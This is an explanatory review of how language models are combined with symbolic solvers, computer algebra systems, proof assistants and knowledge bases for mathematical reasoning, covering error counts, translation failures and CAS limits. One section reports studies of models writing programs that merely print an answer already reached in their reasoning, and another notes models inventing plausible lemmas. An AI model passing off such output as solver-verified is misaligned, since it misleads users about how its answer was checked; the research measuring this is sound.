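# Combining language models with symbolic solvers and knowledge bases: what it fixes in mathematical reasoning and what it does not

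## The parts of a combined system and the errors each could correct

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. With enough training, it can write a solution to a mathematical problem stated in ordinary English, but it does not calculate by rule. When it writes 17 × 24 = 408, it predicts the digits much as it predicts words, and such predictions are sometimes wrong. Other programs have done exact arithmetic, exact algebra and proof checking for decades. Researchers therefore connect language models to these programs, so that the model turns the problem into a plan and the program carries out the steps that follow exact rules.

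How much a solver or knowledge base helps a language model depends on the kind of error the model makes. A calculator will correct a slip in multiplication but won't help a model that multiplied two numbers it should have added. Meadows, James and Freitas argued in 2024 that a solver does not by itself help a model choose the right premises and operations, and that models should also query knowledge bases as they work. Judging that claim requires terms for the different kinds of error and some idea of how often models make each one.

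### The parts, on one problem

A car drives 120 miles from A to B at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road. Its average speed over the round trip is 45 miles per hour. How fast did it drive back? The answer is 36 miles per hour, but a hurried reader answers 30 because 45 is halfway between 30 and 60.

The problem comes from MATH, a test of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced the test. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced an easier one, GSM8K, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each requiring a few steps of arithmetic.

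A model can answer such a problem at once, or it can first write out its solution step by step in ordinary language, without an outside program. This written solution is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it gave 27. After seeing a worked example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

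A symbolic solver is a program that works on formulas by exact rules, such as an equation solver or a logic solver. A computer algebra system (CAS), such as SymPy, Mathematica or WolframAlpha, is a symbolic solver for algebra and calculus. Suppose a car drives 120 miles at 60 mph and returns the same distance at x mph, averaging 45 mph overall. The trip takes 2 + 120/x hours, so the equation is 240/(2 + 120/x) = 45, which SymPy solves to give x = 36. If the model instead gives SymPy the equation (60 + x)/2 = 45, which averages the two speeds, SymPy solves it just as reliably and returns 30, which is the wrong speed.

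Writing that equation down is a small example of formalization, which means translating a problem or proof from ordinary language into code, equations or logic that a program can process. Sending the equation to SymPy partway through a solution is a tool call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs it and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues.

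A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. Suppose a proof goes from ab = ac to b = c. Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that a is not zero, and Lean rejects the step if that proof is missing, an omission that a person reading quickly might well overlook.

A knowledge base is an organized store of definitions, theorems or facts that a program can search. Retrieval means searching it and adding the results to the model's input. In the car example, the useful entry would be the definition of average speed as total distance divided by total time. That definition is a premise, which is any fact, definition, assumption or earlier result that a step relies on.

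### Four stages and a product

Solving the car problem takes four kinds of work. The first is understanding the situation, which here means recognizing that the car takes the same road both ways and so travels 240 miles in all. The second is selection, which includes choosing the definition of average speed (premise selection) and choosing to write and solve one equation in x (operation selection). The third is execution, or carrying out the chosen operation correctly. The fourth is checking the result: 2 hours out and 3 hours 20 minutes back make 5 hours 20 minutes, and 240 miles in that time is 45 miles per hour.

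Researchers can measure some of these abilities separately. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used questions such as "Weng earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. How much does she earn?" They asked models for the expression 12 × (50/60) in one test and for its value in another. Answering the original question correctly requires both steps. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, the chance of a right answer is the product of the two success rates.

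The same reasoning extends to the stages above. Write u for the rate at which a model understands problems correctly, s for the rate at which it then selects well, and e for the rate at which it executes without a slip. Then, roughly,

accuracy ≈ u × s × e.

As an illustration with hypothetical numbers, let u = 0.90, s = 0.85 and e = 0.80, which gives an accuracy of 0.61. Adding a solver that makes no errors raises e to 1 and accuracy to 0.77. But the problem must first be translated into a form the solver can process. If translation succeeds 92% of the time, accuracy falls to 0.70.

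The solver improves accuracy only if translation succeeds more often than the model's own execution, which here means more than 80% of the time. A model that calculates more accurately gains less from it, and with e = 0.95 the solver would lower the score from 0.73 to 0.70. Even a perfect solver cannot raise accuracy above u × s, because it works on whatever the model has understood and chosen.

The formula does not account for checking, which is useful because it can send a wrong answer back for another attempt.

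### Where the product is too simple

Multiplying the rates assumes that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. In practice, an error at one stage can cause errors at later stages. *EternalMath* (2026), a test that turns theorems from recent research papers into questions with a definite answer, includes a manual review of 100 failed solutions. In the most common pattern, a model lacked a specialized theorem, invented a plausible-looking lemma to fill the gap, and then reasoned from that lemma.

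Adding a tool can also change stages it was not meant to affect. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared models with and without a code interpreter and found fewer arithmetic and algebraic errors with it. However, logical errors and unjustified assumptions became more common in nearly all cases, and fewer solutions were free of errors. Another language model did the grading, so the sizes of these changes may be inaccurate. Still, if the solver had a similar effect in the worked example and lowered s from 0.85 to 0.80, accuracy would be 0.66 instead of 0.70, a loss of nearly half the gain over 0.61.

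Retries, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If a perfect check rejects every wrong answer and each attempt independently has a 0.61 chance of success, two attempts succeed 85% of the time and three attempts 94%. In experiments, retries help, but much less than this. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model with a calculator solved 35.8% of 1,024 new puzzles in one attempt, against 26.4% without the calculator. With sixteen attempts, and counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, the calculator model reached 73.7%. Independent attempts would have reached 99.9%, so the failures were concentrated on certain puzzles. For roughly a quarter of the puzzles, the model found no workable plan in sixteen attempts, and planning errors were much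 more common on puzzles with four numbers than with three. Countdown is also well suited to retries because anyone can check an answer by evaluating one expression, which is not possible for a word problem.

A system with tools can still make computation errors. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) had models predict the output of code and supplied tool results where they had computed wrongly. Gemini 2.5's computation errors fell from 82 to 36. Some errors occurred after the model already had the correct value. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may also skip the tool call, do a small multiplication itself and get it wrong.

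### What went wrong in 583 solutions

Replacing invented rates with real frequencies requires reading failed solutions and labeling the mistakes. Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida published such a count in September 2026, in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, attempt each of the 5,000 test problems of MATH once, by chain of thought and without tools. They excluded solutions that ran out of space before reaching an answer and answers that differed from the official one only in form, then sorted the remaining 583 wrong answers by hand.

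Yoshida and colleagues counted 582 errors, of which 185 were in problem understanding, 32 in concept knowledge, 135 in arithmetic and algebraic manipulation, and 230 in logic and reasoning. Another 52 labels went to a residual class, mostly answers that the model derived correctly and then copied out wrongly. The table breaks the 582 down further. Its last column is an inference from the class definitions, but Yoshida and colleagues themselves recommend calculators and CAS for the arithmetic class.

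| Error | Count | Share of 582 | Part that might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numerical calculation | 61 | 10.5% | Calculator |
| Wrong algebraic manipulation | 39 | 6.7% | CAS |
| Miscounting a set or misjudging size and order | 35 | 6.0% | Short program |
| Misremembered formula or confused concepts | 32 | 5.5% | Knowledge base |
| Theorem misapplied, often with its conditions unmet | 77 | 13.2% | Knowledge base or proof assistant |
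| Conclusion that does not follow | 57 | 9.8% | Proof assistant |
| Other logic and reasoning errors | 96 | 16.5% | Mostly none |
| Problem misunderstood | 185 | 31.8% | None |

An exact calculator could therefore correct about a tenth of these errors. A CAS could correct 17%, and a program that also counts and compares could correct 23%. These figures are upper limits, because some solutions contain more than one class of error, and a solution with its arithmetic corrected may still be wrong. Correcting all 135 arithmetic and algebraic errors would raise the score on the 5,000 test problems by at most 2.7 percentage points.

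A calculator does not help when the model misunderstands the problem. One such problem asks for the smallest number of eggs a friend could have, given that there are at least 200 and that packing them in twelves or thirteens leaves one over each time. The model multiplied 12 by 13, added 1 and answered 157. The arithmetic is correct, but the model ignored the 200-egg minimum, and the right answer is 313. A further 69 of the 185 involved misreading a diagram, table or graph. Diagrams in MATH can be given as drawing code, so a text-only model has to work out the picture from the code.

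In the knowledge rows, Llama seldom recalled a formula incorrectly. Far more often it applied a theorem that did not fit, for instance because the problem failed to meet the theorem's conditions. A knowledge base that returns only the formula would address the rarer mistake. One that also returns the conditions and makes the model check them might address the more common mistake, though we can't tell from the count whether it would.

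The error classification covers only one model, Llama, on one test, and Llama is no longer a strong model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that models of similar size share these errors. Their evidence is that a prompt with five checking questions, written with Llama's errors in mind, also reduced wrong answers by Qwen3-32B and gemma-2-27b-it. This evidence is indirect because they did not classify the other models' errors. The prompt also helped Llama itself only slightly, cutting its wrong answers from about 1,111 to 1,079 on 4,300 problems.

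### How the calculator's share varies

Other counts give very different shares, partly because the models produce their answers in different ways. Models that answer without writing out steps fail mostly at computing. Cheng and colleagues found this for Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K. Chain of thought raised accuracy at evaluating expressions by 59 percentage points on average, but accuracy at writing an expression in symbols by only 7. Chain of thought therefore already supplies much of what a calculator offers. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) examined a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. The model worked from a ready-made plan, and in 100 of its 169 failures on GSM8K the plan was right and the arithmetic was wrong.

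In 2022, Wei and colleagues isolated the value of a calculator by using Python to recompute every equation in finished chains of thought, so the model did not have to translate the problem into code or decide when to call a tool. On GSM8K, this raised the score of Google's LaMDA from 14.3% to 17.8% and that of the larger PaLM 540B from 56.9% to 58.6%. Under the product model, dividing the score before by the score after gives the rate of successful execution, which is about 0.80 for LaMDA and 0.97 for PaLM. PaLM's arithmetic was therefore nearly perfect, yet even with a calculator it got 41% of these grade-school problems wrong. Similarly, in a review of 50 wrong LaMDA answers, a calculator alone would have corrected only 4, while another 17 contained arithmetic errors along with other mistakes.

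With harder problems and later models, a calculator could correct a modest share of the errors. In *Magenta* (2026), which joins a reasoning model to Lean in a loop, a 7-billion-parameter model made 14 mathematical errors on the 2026 AIME, an American high-school contest. Three were errors of arithmetic, algebra or counting, and four came from misreading or miscopying the problem, such as turning 17017 into 107017. Fourteen errors are too few to give reliable percentages.

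In a larger sample, 100 reviewed failures on the research-level questions of *EternalMath*, 26 of the 246 errors (10.6%) were calculation mistakes. GPT-5.2, the strongest model on that test in January 2026 but since overtaken, scored 49.4% unaided and 51.6% with a Python interpreter. Giving models the relevant theorems and definitions from the source papers also raised scores only marginally, which weakens the case that a knowledge base can supply what a calculator does not.

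## Translating a problem into code, equations or logic

How often a language model translates a problem correctly for a solver depends on the model, the problem, and the form the translation has to take.

### One problem in three forms

*Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers* (He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples away, he will have 13 left. How many does he have now? The answer is 23, because 23 + 3 = 26 and half of 26 is 13.

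The oldest of the three forms is a short program. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) prompts a model with a few word problems, each with a Python solution but no final answer, then runs the code the model writes for a new problem. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The code multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23, and each calculation uses values set in earlier lines.

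The apple story starts from an unknown number, so a program can't follow it in order. The model has to work backwards, doubling 13 to undo the halving and then subtracting 3 to undo the gift. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, instead wrote a program that computes (13 + 3) × 2 = 32. Its chain-of-thought answer was also 32.

He-Yueya and colleagues had the model write equations. For example, let a be the number of apples Bob has now and b the number Alice gives him, so b = 3. Then c = a + b, d = c/2 and d = 13, and the unknown is a. SymPy solves these equations and returns 23. In Python, c = a + b is an instruction that fails if a has no value yet. As an equation, it holds even when a is unknown, so the model can write the equations in the order the story gives the facts and leave SymPy to work backwards to a.

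*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had the model write logical constraints for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying all the given conditions at once. The apple problem looks almost the same in this form, but Z3 also accepts conditions that are awkward to write as equations, such as "if the first box is empty, the second is not", alongside arithmetic.

All three groups tested Codex, so their scores are roughly comparable. On GSM8K, accuracy was 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with chain of thought. Gao and colleagues also made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy on it was 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain of thought. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same with large numbers as with small ones, so the failures were mostly arithmetic errors.

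Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, arrived at much the same method in the same month, and let the program call SymPy to solve equations for an unknown, such as an interest rate. Like Wei and colleagues, they also tried using a calculator to recompute the arithmetic in finished chains of thought. The calculator raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs raised it to 71.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the calculator's rigid processing of the text, which can miss calculations that need correcting.

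Equations did best on problems where the unknown comes early in the story. He-Yueya and colleagues collected 222 word problems from algebra textbooks, and translating them into equations solved 76.3%, compared with 56.2% for programs and 47.9% for chain of thought. On GSM8K, programs did better than equations, at 73.3% and 69.4%. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern within GSM8K. Constraints scored 69.4% and programs 43.4% on a subset whose solutions need systems of equations, but the two were about level on the whole test, at 71.8% and 72.7%. Most GSM8K problems can be worked forwards, and for those a list of constraints has no advantage over a program.

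### What the solver takes over

When He-Yueya and colleagues removed SymPy and asked Codex to solve its own equations, its GSM8K score fell from 69.4% to 22.4%. The drop overstates the solver's contribution, because Codex had to give the answer immediately after the equations, with no written working, and it scores only about 20% on GSM8K whenever it answers without working.

Ye and colleagues ran a fairer comparison. They had Codex write constraints and then solve them in one of three ways:

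| Who solves the constraints | GSM8K | Subset needing systems of equations |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, answering at once | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Codex, with written working | 63.2% | 54.5% |
| Z3 | 71.7% | 69.4% |

Z3 raised accuracy by 8.5 points on GSM8K and 15 points on the harder subset, compared with a model that could write out its algebra. Writing the constraints down first, even without a solver, scored 8 points higher on that subset than plain chain of thought, which scored 46.5%.

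Ye and colleagues then read 40 problems from the harder subset that Z3 had solved and Codex, working in text from the constraints, had not. In 72.5% of them Codex had followed a wrong line of reasoning, for instance by manipulating the equations incorrectly, and in the rest it had made a calculation error. Choosing the next algebraic step is operation selection, and here the solver did it. These results therefore count against half of the claim by Meadows, James and Freitas, because a solver that accepts constraints does choose the operations, at least for problems that fit its language.

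Z3 cannot supply premises that the model leaves out. If the model never writes that average speed is total distance divided by total time, Z3 cannot add it. Z3 can also become very slow on nonlinear arithmetic and on complex statements about "all" or "some" objects, and some mathematical theories are hard to encode for it.

A solver does more of the work as the number of unknowns grows. *Solving for X and Beyond* (Kao, Wang and Hsieh, 2024) introduces BeyondX, a test of 464 word problems with three, four or five unknowns. A language model made them by adding unknowns to easier problems, one at a time. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved nearly 90% of problems with one or two unknowns and about 20% of those with five.

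Kao and colleagues then had the weaker GPT-3.5 write equations for SymPy, after the model had generated its own worked examples. This solved 85.2% of problems with one unknown, 90.0% with three and 66.7% with five, with 60 problems in each group. When GPT-3.5 solved the equations itself, the scores were 59.3%, 43.0% and 15.0%. The solver raised accuracy by 26 points with one unknown and 52 points with five.

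The prompt also mattered a great deal. The one He-Yueya and colleagues wrote for simpler problems, also used with SymPy, solved 55.2% of the BeyondX problems with three unknowns but only 5.4% of those with five.

### Large searches and unstated rules

These early results used models that were poor at written reasoning. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, released in 2024. GPT-4o either solved each problem by chain of thought or translated it into code. The code was in Prolog, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, or in Python with a library that solves equations or constraints.

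The benchmarks included GSM8K, GSM-Hard and GSM-Reversed. GSM-Reversed gives the final answer to a GSM8K problem and hides one of the starting numbers. ZebraLogic puzzles describe a row of houses, each with its own occupant, favorite color, lunch and so on, which the solver must work out from clues such as "Peter is directly left of the spaghetti eater". EntailmentBank asks for a chain of inferences from known facts, written in ordinary sentences, to a stated conclusion.

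The table gives GPT-4o's scores in percent, with Prolog before the slash and Python after it. The last column adds a worked example of declarative code, which states the conditions of the problem and leaves the solving to the library.

| Test | Chain of thought | Code, no example | Code, declarative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 85.8 / 87.7 | – |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 / 87.6 | 87.8 / 87.5 |
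| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 / 75.7 | 78.0 / 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9 | 64.6 / 69.7 | 96.8 / 96.4 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 / 26.5 | 44.0 / 62.1 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 / – | – |

In GSM-Reversed, as in the apple problem, the unknown is at the start of the story. In 2023, equations beat chain of thought by nearly 30 points on problems of this kind. GPT-4o, however, scored slightly higher when it worked backwards in ordinary language than when it used a solver, so stating equations no longer gave an advantage, at least for school algebra.

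The advantage was very large on the hard puzzles. A puzzle with H houses and F kinds of feature has (H!)^F possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three features, about 330,000 for four and four, and about 1.4 × 10^17 for six and six. A solver tries a value, works out its consequences and backtracks if they conflict. GPT-4o, using chain of thought, tended to make one deduction after another without trying alternatives, and often drew conclusions that didn't follow from the clues. Even CodeLlama-13B, a small model, reached 20.0% on the hard puzzles by writing Python, more than twice GPT-4o's score without code. CodeLlama-13B had scored only 22.1% on GSM8K by chain of thought.

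Even with a solver, larger puzzles were harder. With Python and a declarative example, GPT-4o solved 75% of the puzzles with four houses and four features but only 12.5% of those with six houses and six features. One reason is that larger puzzles need more clues, and the model has to translate every one correctly. If it translates each clue correctly 98% of the time, it translates all the clues in a 20-clue puzzle correctly 67% of the time. The search may also fail. In Prolog, the score fell from 70% on puzzles with four houses and five features to zero on those with four houses and six features. A drop that sudden looks more like a program running out of time than a model losing its ability to translate.

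EntailmentBank shows the opposite problem. Its facts are ordinary sentences, for instance that when plants absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, the amount left there is reduced. A reader links "absorb" to "reduced" without noticing a step, but Prolog needs a rule for it, so the model has to identify the missing rule and write it. He and Wang found the same failure in GSM-Reversed, where the everyday meanings of words imply some of the arithmetic. The 27.4% probably underestimates what translation could do on this test, because GPT-4o wrote only Prolog there and had no worked example.

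Models can sometimes supply an unstated rule. Ye and colleagues saw Codex correctly interpret "animals" in one problem as the chickens and cows together, and use the fact that red is a primary color when a board game's rules required it. But the solver needs every such rule to be explicit, so the more unstated rules a problem relies on, the more chances the model has to leave one out.

The declarative example raised GPT-4o's average on the puzzles in Python from 38.1% to 71.7%. It showed the model how to copy each sentence of the problem into a comment and write the matching line of code below it. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step code and skip steps in the reasoning. On GSM-Hard, the example raised Prolog scores by nearly 7 points but lowered Python scores by 3, so it seems to matter mainly when the problem calls for a search.

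He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem has a large search space and few unstated rules. That fits their data, but newer models perform differently without a solver. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning before they answer. The tasks were the ZebraLogic puzzles and three kinds of scheduling problem, 100 of each. GPT-4o had gained most from a solver on problems of this sort.

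Translation now did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 pairings of model and task according to the paper's abstract, or 16 according to its body. It was also no more robust as the problems grew. In 10 of the 12 cases examined for Python, the score on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half the score on the fifth with the fewest.

### What goes wrong in the translation

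Kao and colleagues sorted 69 of GPT-3.5's failures on BeyondX. In 12 of them (17.4%), the model wrote too few or too many equations. In 31 (44.9%), it wrote the right number of equations but got at least one wrong. In the other 26 (37.7%), the software couldn't extract any equations because of the answer's format. Better formatting removes the last kind of failure. The first two kinds, 62% of the total, are failures to understand or state the problem.

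Stronger models make fewer formatting errors, but they still misstate constraints. Amonkar and colleagues read 80 failed translations by Qwen3 and GPT-5 and found a misstated constraint in most of them, including 95% of Qwen3's. Missing constraints and misuse of the solver were much less common. The mistakes were often trivial, such as mistaking a start time for an end time or writing a window as 9:16 when the problem gives 9:18.

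In logic the slips can be even smaller. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists some typical ones for first-order logic, the standard language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". If a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, the solver treats them as two unrelated relations. Dropping the symbol for "all", or adding a premise that the text doesn't contain, can also produce a wrong verdict.

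*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that models sometimes leave out part of a statement, and that some English sentences are too ambiguous to have a single correct translation. Theorem statements can also be mistranslated into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of one theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed, but only one means what the English says.

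It is hard to say how common each type of translation error is across the field, because error rates from different studies are not directly comparable. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers still lack a unified formulation of the task.

### Repair by error message

A solver can show that something is wrong before anyone checks the answer. Ye and colleagues distinguish three such results from Z3. "Error" means that the constraints are malformed or that the solver ran out of time. "Unsatisfiable" means that the constraints contradict each other, as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do. "Ambiguous" means that more than one answer fits the constraints.

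The apple problem can produce the last of these. Suppose the model declares a to be a whole number and writes (a + 3)/2 = 13. Z3 drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so both 23 and 24 satisfy the equation. This result reveals an error that a reader of the formula would probably miss.

These replies let the system withhold an answer. On the subset of GSM8K that needs systems of equations, the constraint method answered 90% of the problems and was right on 77.1% of those, while programs answered 95.8% and were right on 45.2% of those. The constraint method still gave a wrong answer without warning on 20.6% of all problems in the subset, since a translation can be consistent and complete but describe the wrong situation.

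He and Wang measured how scores change when the software returns the error message and asks for new code, allowing one, two or ten attempts. With Prolog and no example, GPT-4o's score on GSM-Hard rose from 49% with one attempt to 63% with two and 71% with ten. With a declarative example it rose from 73% to 78%, and with Python and no example only from 75% to 76%. On medium-sized puzzles GPT-4o gained at most two points, and none with the example. Retries repaired code that did not run, so they helped little once GPT-4o wrote code that ran.

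Amonkar and colleagues allowed up to five revisions and saw the same limit in newer models. Revision removed most syntax errors and most cases in which the solver found no plan. It could not correct programs that ran but printed a wrong plan, because they trigger no error message.

To catch errors that the solver does not flag, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, check the equations against simple rules before solving them. If a rule detects, for example, too many equations, the software sends the problem back to a model with the reason. The method asked again in only about a third of cases and kept over 90% of the accuracy of asking again every time. However, people have to write the candidate rules by hand, and the rules describe symptoms such as the number of equations. Most rules of this kind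 would miss an equation that has the usual form but contains the wrong quantity.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a more general check. A model translates a statement into logic, turns the logic back into English and translates that English into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning, by a separate measure, as rules that passed. However, the check misses a condition dropped in the first translation, because the condition is then also missing from the English and the second formula, so the two formulas agree.

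### Programs that already contain the answer

A generated program can also output a correct answer without encoding the problem. Amonkar and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1, when asked for a program to plan a trip, sometimes worked out the itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that simply printed it, with no constraints or search. Anyone who trusts the itinerary because a program produced it is relying on the model's chain of thought.

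*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 2,000 translations of scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The translations came from three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B, which were prompted to leave the solving to the program. Another language model labeled the results, and its labels matched reference labels in 90% to 98% of cases. The study excluded the strongest closed models because their interfaces return at most a summary of the reasoning.

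In 85% of the translations, the model did some of the solver's work in its reasoning by trying out and rejecting values, which used 24% of all reasoning tokens. Most of this work was wasted, because 1,628 of the 1,791 programs that ran did not take the answer from the reasoning, and most of those computed it from scratch. The other 163 (9%) reused at least part of the answer. Only 47 printed the answer outright, and 40 of those came from GPT-OSS on a single task.

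A test that checks only the output can't show whether a program searched for its answer or printed one already reached in the reasoning. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the reasoning passed. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it were right, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched. However, 37 of those 84 programs reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The most likely explanation is that both started from the same misreading of the problem.

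Warnings in the prompt reduced solving in the reasoning by about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues reduced it by 97% by replacing every person, time, duration and place with a placeholder such as Person1 or T3, and giving the program the real values only when it ran. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.9. The technique requires problems whose values can be separated from their structure, and the researchers used it on only two scheduling tasks. Qwen's reasoning also grew 54% longer, apparently because the model had to allow for values it couldn't see.

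## Carrying out the calculation with a computer algebra system

After the model translates a problem correctly, the CAS still has to do the calculation. This is easy for school word problems, and SymPy solves the car equation reliably. Integrals, limits and differential equations are harder, and a CAS may return no answer, an answer too long to use, or occasionally a wrong one.

### How a CAS works

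A CAS stores a formula as a tree. For x² + 2x, the top of the tree is a sum, the two branches below it are a power and a product, and the tips are x and whole numbers. Every operation follows a rule that replaces one part of the tree with another. Numbers stay exact, with 1/3 kept as a fraction and √2 as a symbol whose square is 2, so rounding errors can't build up over a long calculation.

A computer algebra system can easily simplify a polynomial by multiplying it out and collecting equal powers, which is how it finds that (x + 1)² − x² − 2x − 1 is zero. No such method works for formulas in general. In 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether a formula made from x, rational numbers, π, ln 2, exponentials, sines and absolute values is zero for every x. SymPy's simplification command therefore tries a series of rewriting rules and returns the simplest result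 it finds, which may not be the simplest possible.

A student would integrate x²e^x by parts twice. A CAS can instead use an algorithm that Robert Risch published in 1969, which uses a theorem about the form an answer must take. Here, if an answer in ordinary functions exists, it is q·e^x for some polynomial q. The derivative of q·e^x is (q′ + q)e^x, so q must satisfy q′ + q = x². Substituting q = ax² + bx + c and matching powers of x gives a = 1, 2a + b = 0 and b + c = 0. So q = x² − 2x + 2, and the integral is e^x(x² − 2x + 2).

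The same method can prove that a function has no elementary antiderivative. For e^(x²), the condition becomes q′ + 2xq = 1. No polynomial q satisfies it, because q′ can't cancel the highest power of x in 2xq, and a further argument rules out fractions. SymPy then expresses the integral using a special function defined for the purpose. The complete algorithm is long and difficult to program, so most systems implement part of it and supplement it with tables of known integrals and rules of thumb.

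To solve a system of equations, a CAS eliminates unknowns one at a time. For a single polynomial equation, it tries factoring and the known general formulas, which exist only up to degree four. The solutions of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, for example, cannot be written with radicals, so SymPy represents each one as an exact object and can compute it to any number of digits.

Within this range, the CAS chooses the operations, much as Z3 did when Codex gave it constraints. The model only has to specify the task, such as integrating an expression or solving an equation.

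### Where the exactness ends

Each rewriting step is exact, but a CAS has only the rules its programmers gave it. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, a test of symbolic mathematics, list ten complicated expressions that all equal 1. SymPy failed to simplify two of them. One is

sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1))) / (Qx).

The expression with the logarithm equals 1. If w is the quantity inside the logarithm, then sinh(log w) = (w − 1/w)/2. Since 1/w = √(Q²x² + 1) − Qx, the numerator is Qx. The other expression is the formula for the tangent of a sum, written in a less recognizable form. All the language models in the test simplified both expressions when given them in isolation.

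Formulas also grow. The determinant of a 3 × 3 array of letters has 6 terms, and that of a 10 × 10 array has 3,628,800. Formulas grow in ordinary calculus too, though less. The answer to one ASyMOB integral has four terms when the problem contains only numbers, and eleven terms, once multiplied out, when five letters replace fixed values.

The answer can also depend on what the system assumes about the symbols. SymPy leaves the square root of x² as it stands until someone declares the sign of x, because the root is x if x is positive and −x if x is negative. If a model declares x positive, SymPy solves x² = 4 and returns only 2, which is correct if x is a length but misses −2 if x is a coordinate. A general formula can also fail for particular values of a symbol. The integral of x²e^(Fx) is e^(Fx)(F²x² − 2Fx + 2)/F³, except when F = 0, where the formula divides by zero and the integral is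 x³/3.

These failures mostly leave a visible trace, such as an unsimplified formula or an integral that comes back unsolved. WolframAlpha produced a worse one. Shalyt and colleagues asked it for the limit, as x approaches 0 from above, of

A · (tan(Bx/2) / (Bx/2))^(3F/(Bx)²).

For small t, tan(t)/t is close to 1 + t²/3. With t = Bx/2, the bracket is close to 1 + B²x²/12. When it is raised to the power 3F/(B²x²), B cancels and the limit is e^(F/4), so the answer is A·e^(F/4). WolframAlpha returned a different formula, with no warning. A numerical test would catch most errors like this one. Setting A = 2, B = 3, F = 4 and x = 0.01 in the original expression gives 5.4368, close to the true limit 2e = 5.4366.

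### A test made only of formulas

ASyMOB contains no word problems, so a model has almost no text to understand or translate. Its 100 seed problems cover integrals (30), differential equations (23), series (22), limits (15) and hypergeometric functions (10). Hypergeometric functions are a family of infinite sums that often reduce to familiar functions. Fifty-five seeds came from university-level benchmarks and mathematical olympiads, and Shalyt and colleagues wrote the rest. They then altered each seed in several ways that don't change the technique it requires, for a total of 35,368 problems.

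The seed in the examples below is the limit just described with no letters in it, whose answer is e^(1/4).

| Kind of problem | What changes | Answer in the example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Nothing | e^(1/4) | 100 |
| Symbolic | One to five letters enter the formula | A·e^(C/4) | 1,348 |
| Numeric, all letters | A random number of up to ten digits replaces every letter | 17·e^(57/4) | 1,100 |
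| Numeric, one letter | One such number enters and the other letters disappear | e^(838310/4) | 3,490 |
| Numeric, repeated | Fifty random draws each of two-digit and three-digit numbers | Varies | 10,000 |
| Equivalent, one place | One expression equal to 1 enters the formula | e^(1/4) | 3,490 |
| Equivalent, all places | Such expressions replace every letter | e^(1/4) | 15,840 |

The alterations make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published solution. On average, models solved 74.6% of the seed problems and 46.8% of the whole set. Many did worse with numbers than with letters, although a solution with letters gives the numerical answer by substitution. Replacing every letter with 1 also lowered scores, even though it only restores the original problem in a clumsier form.

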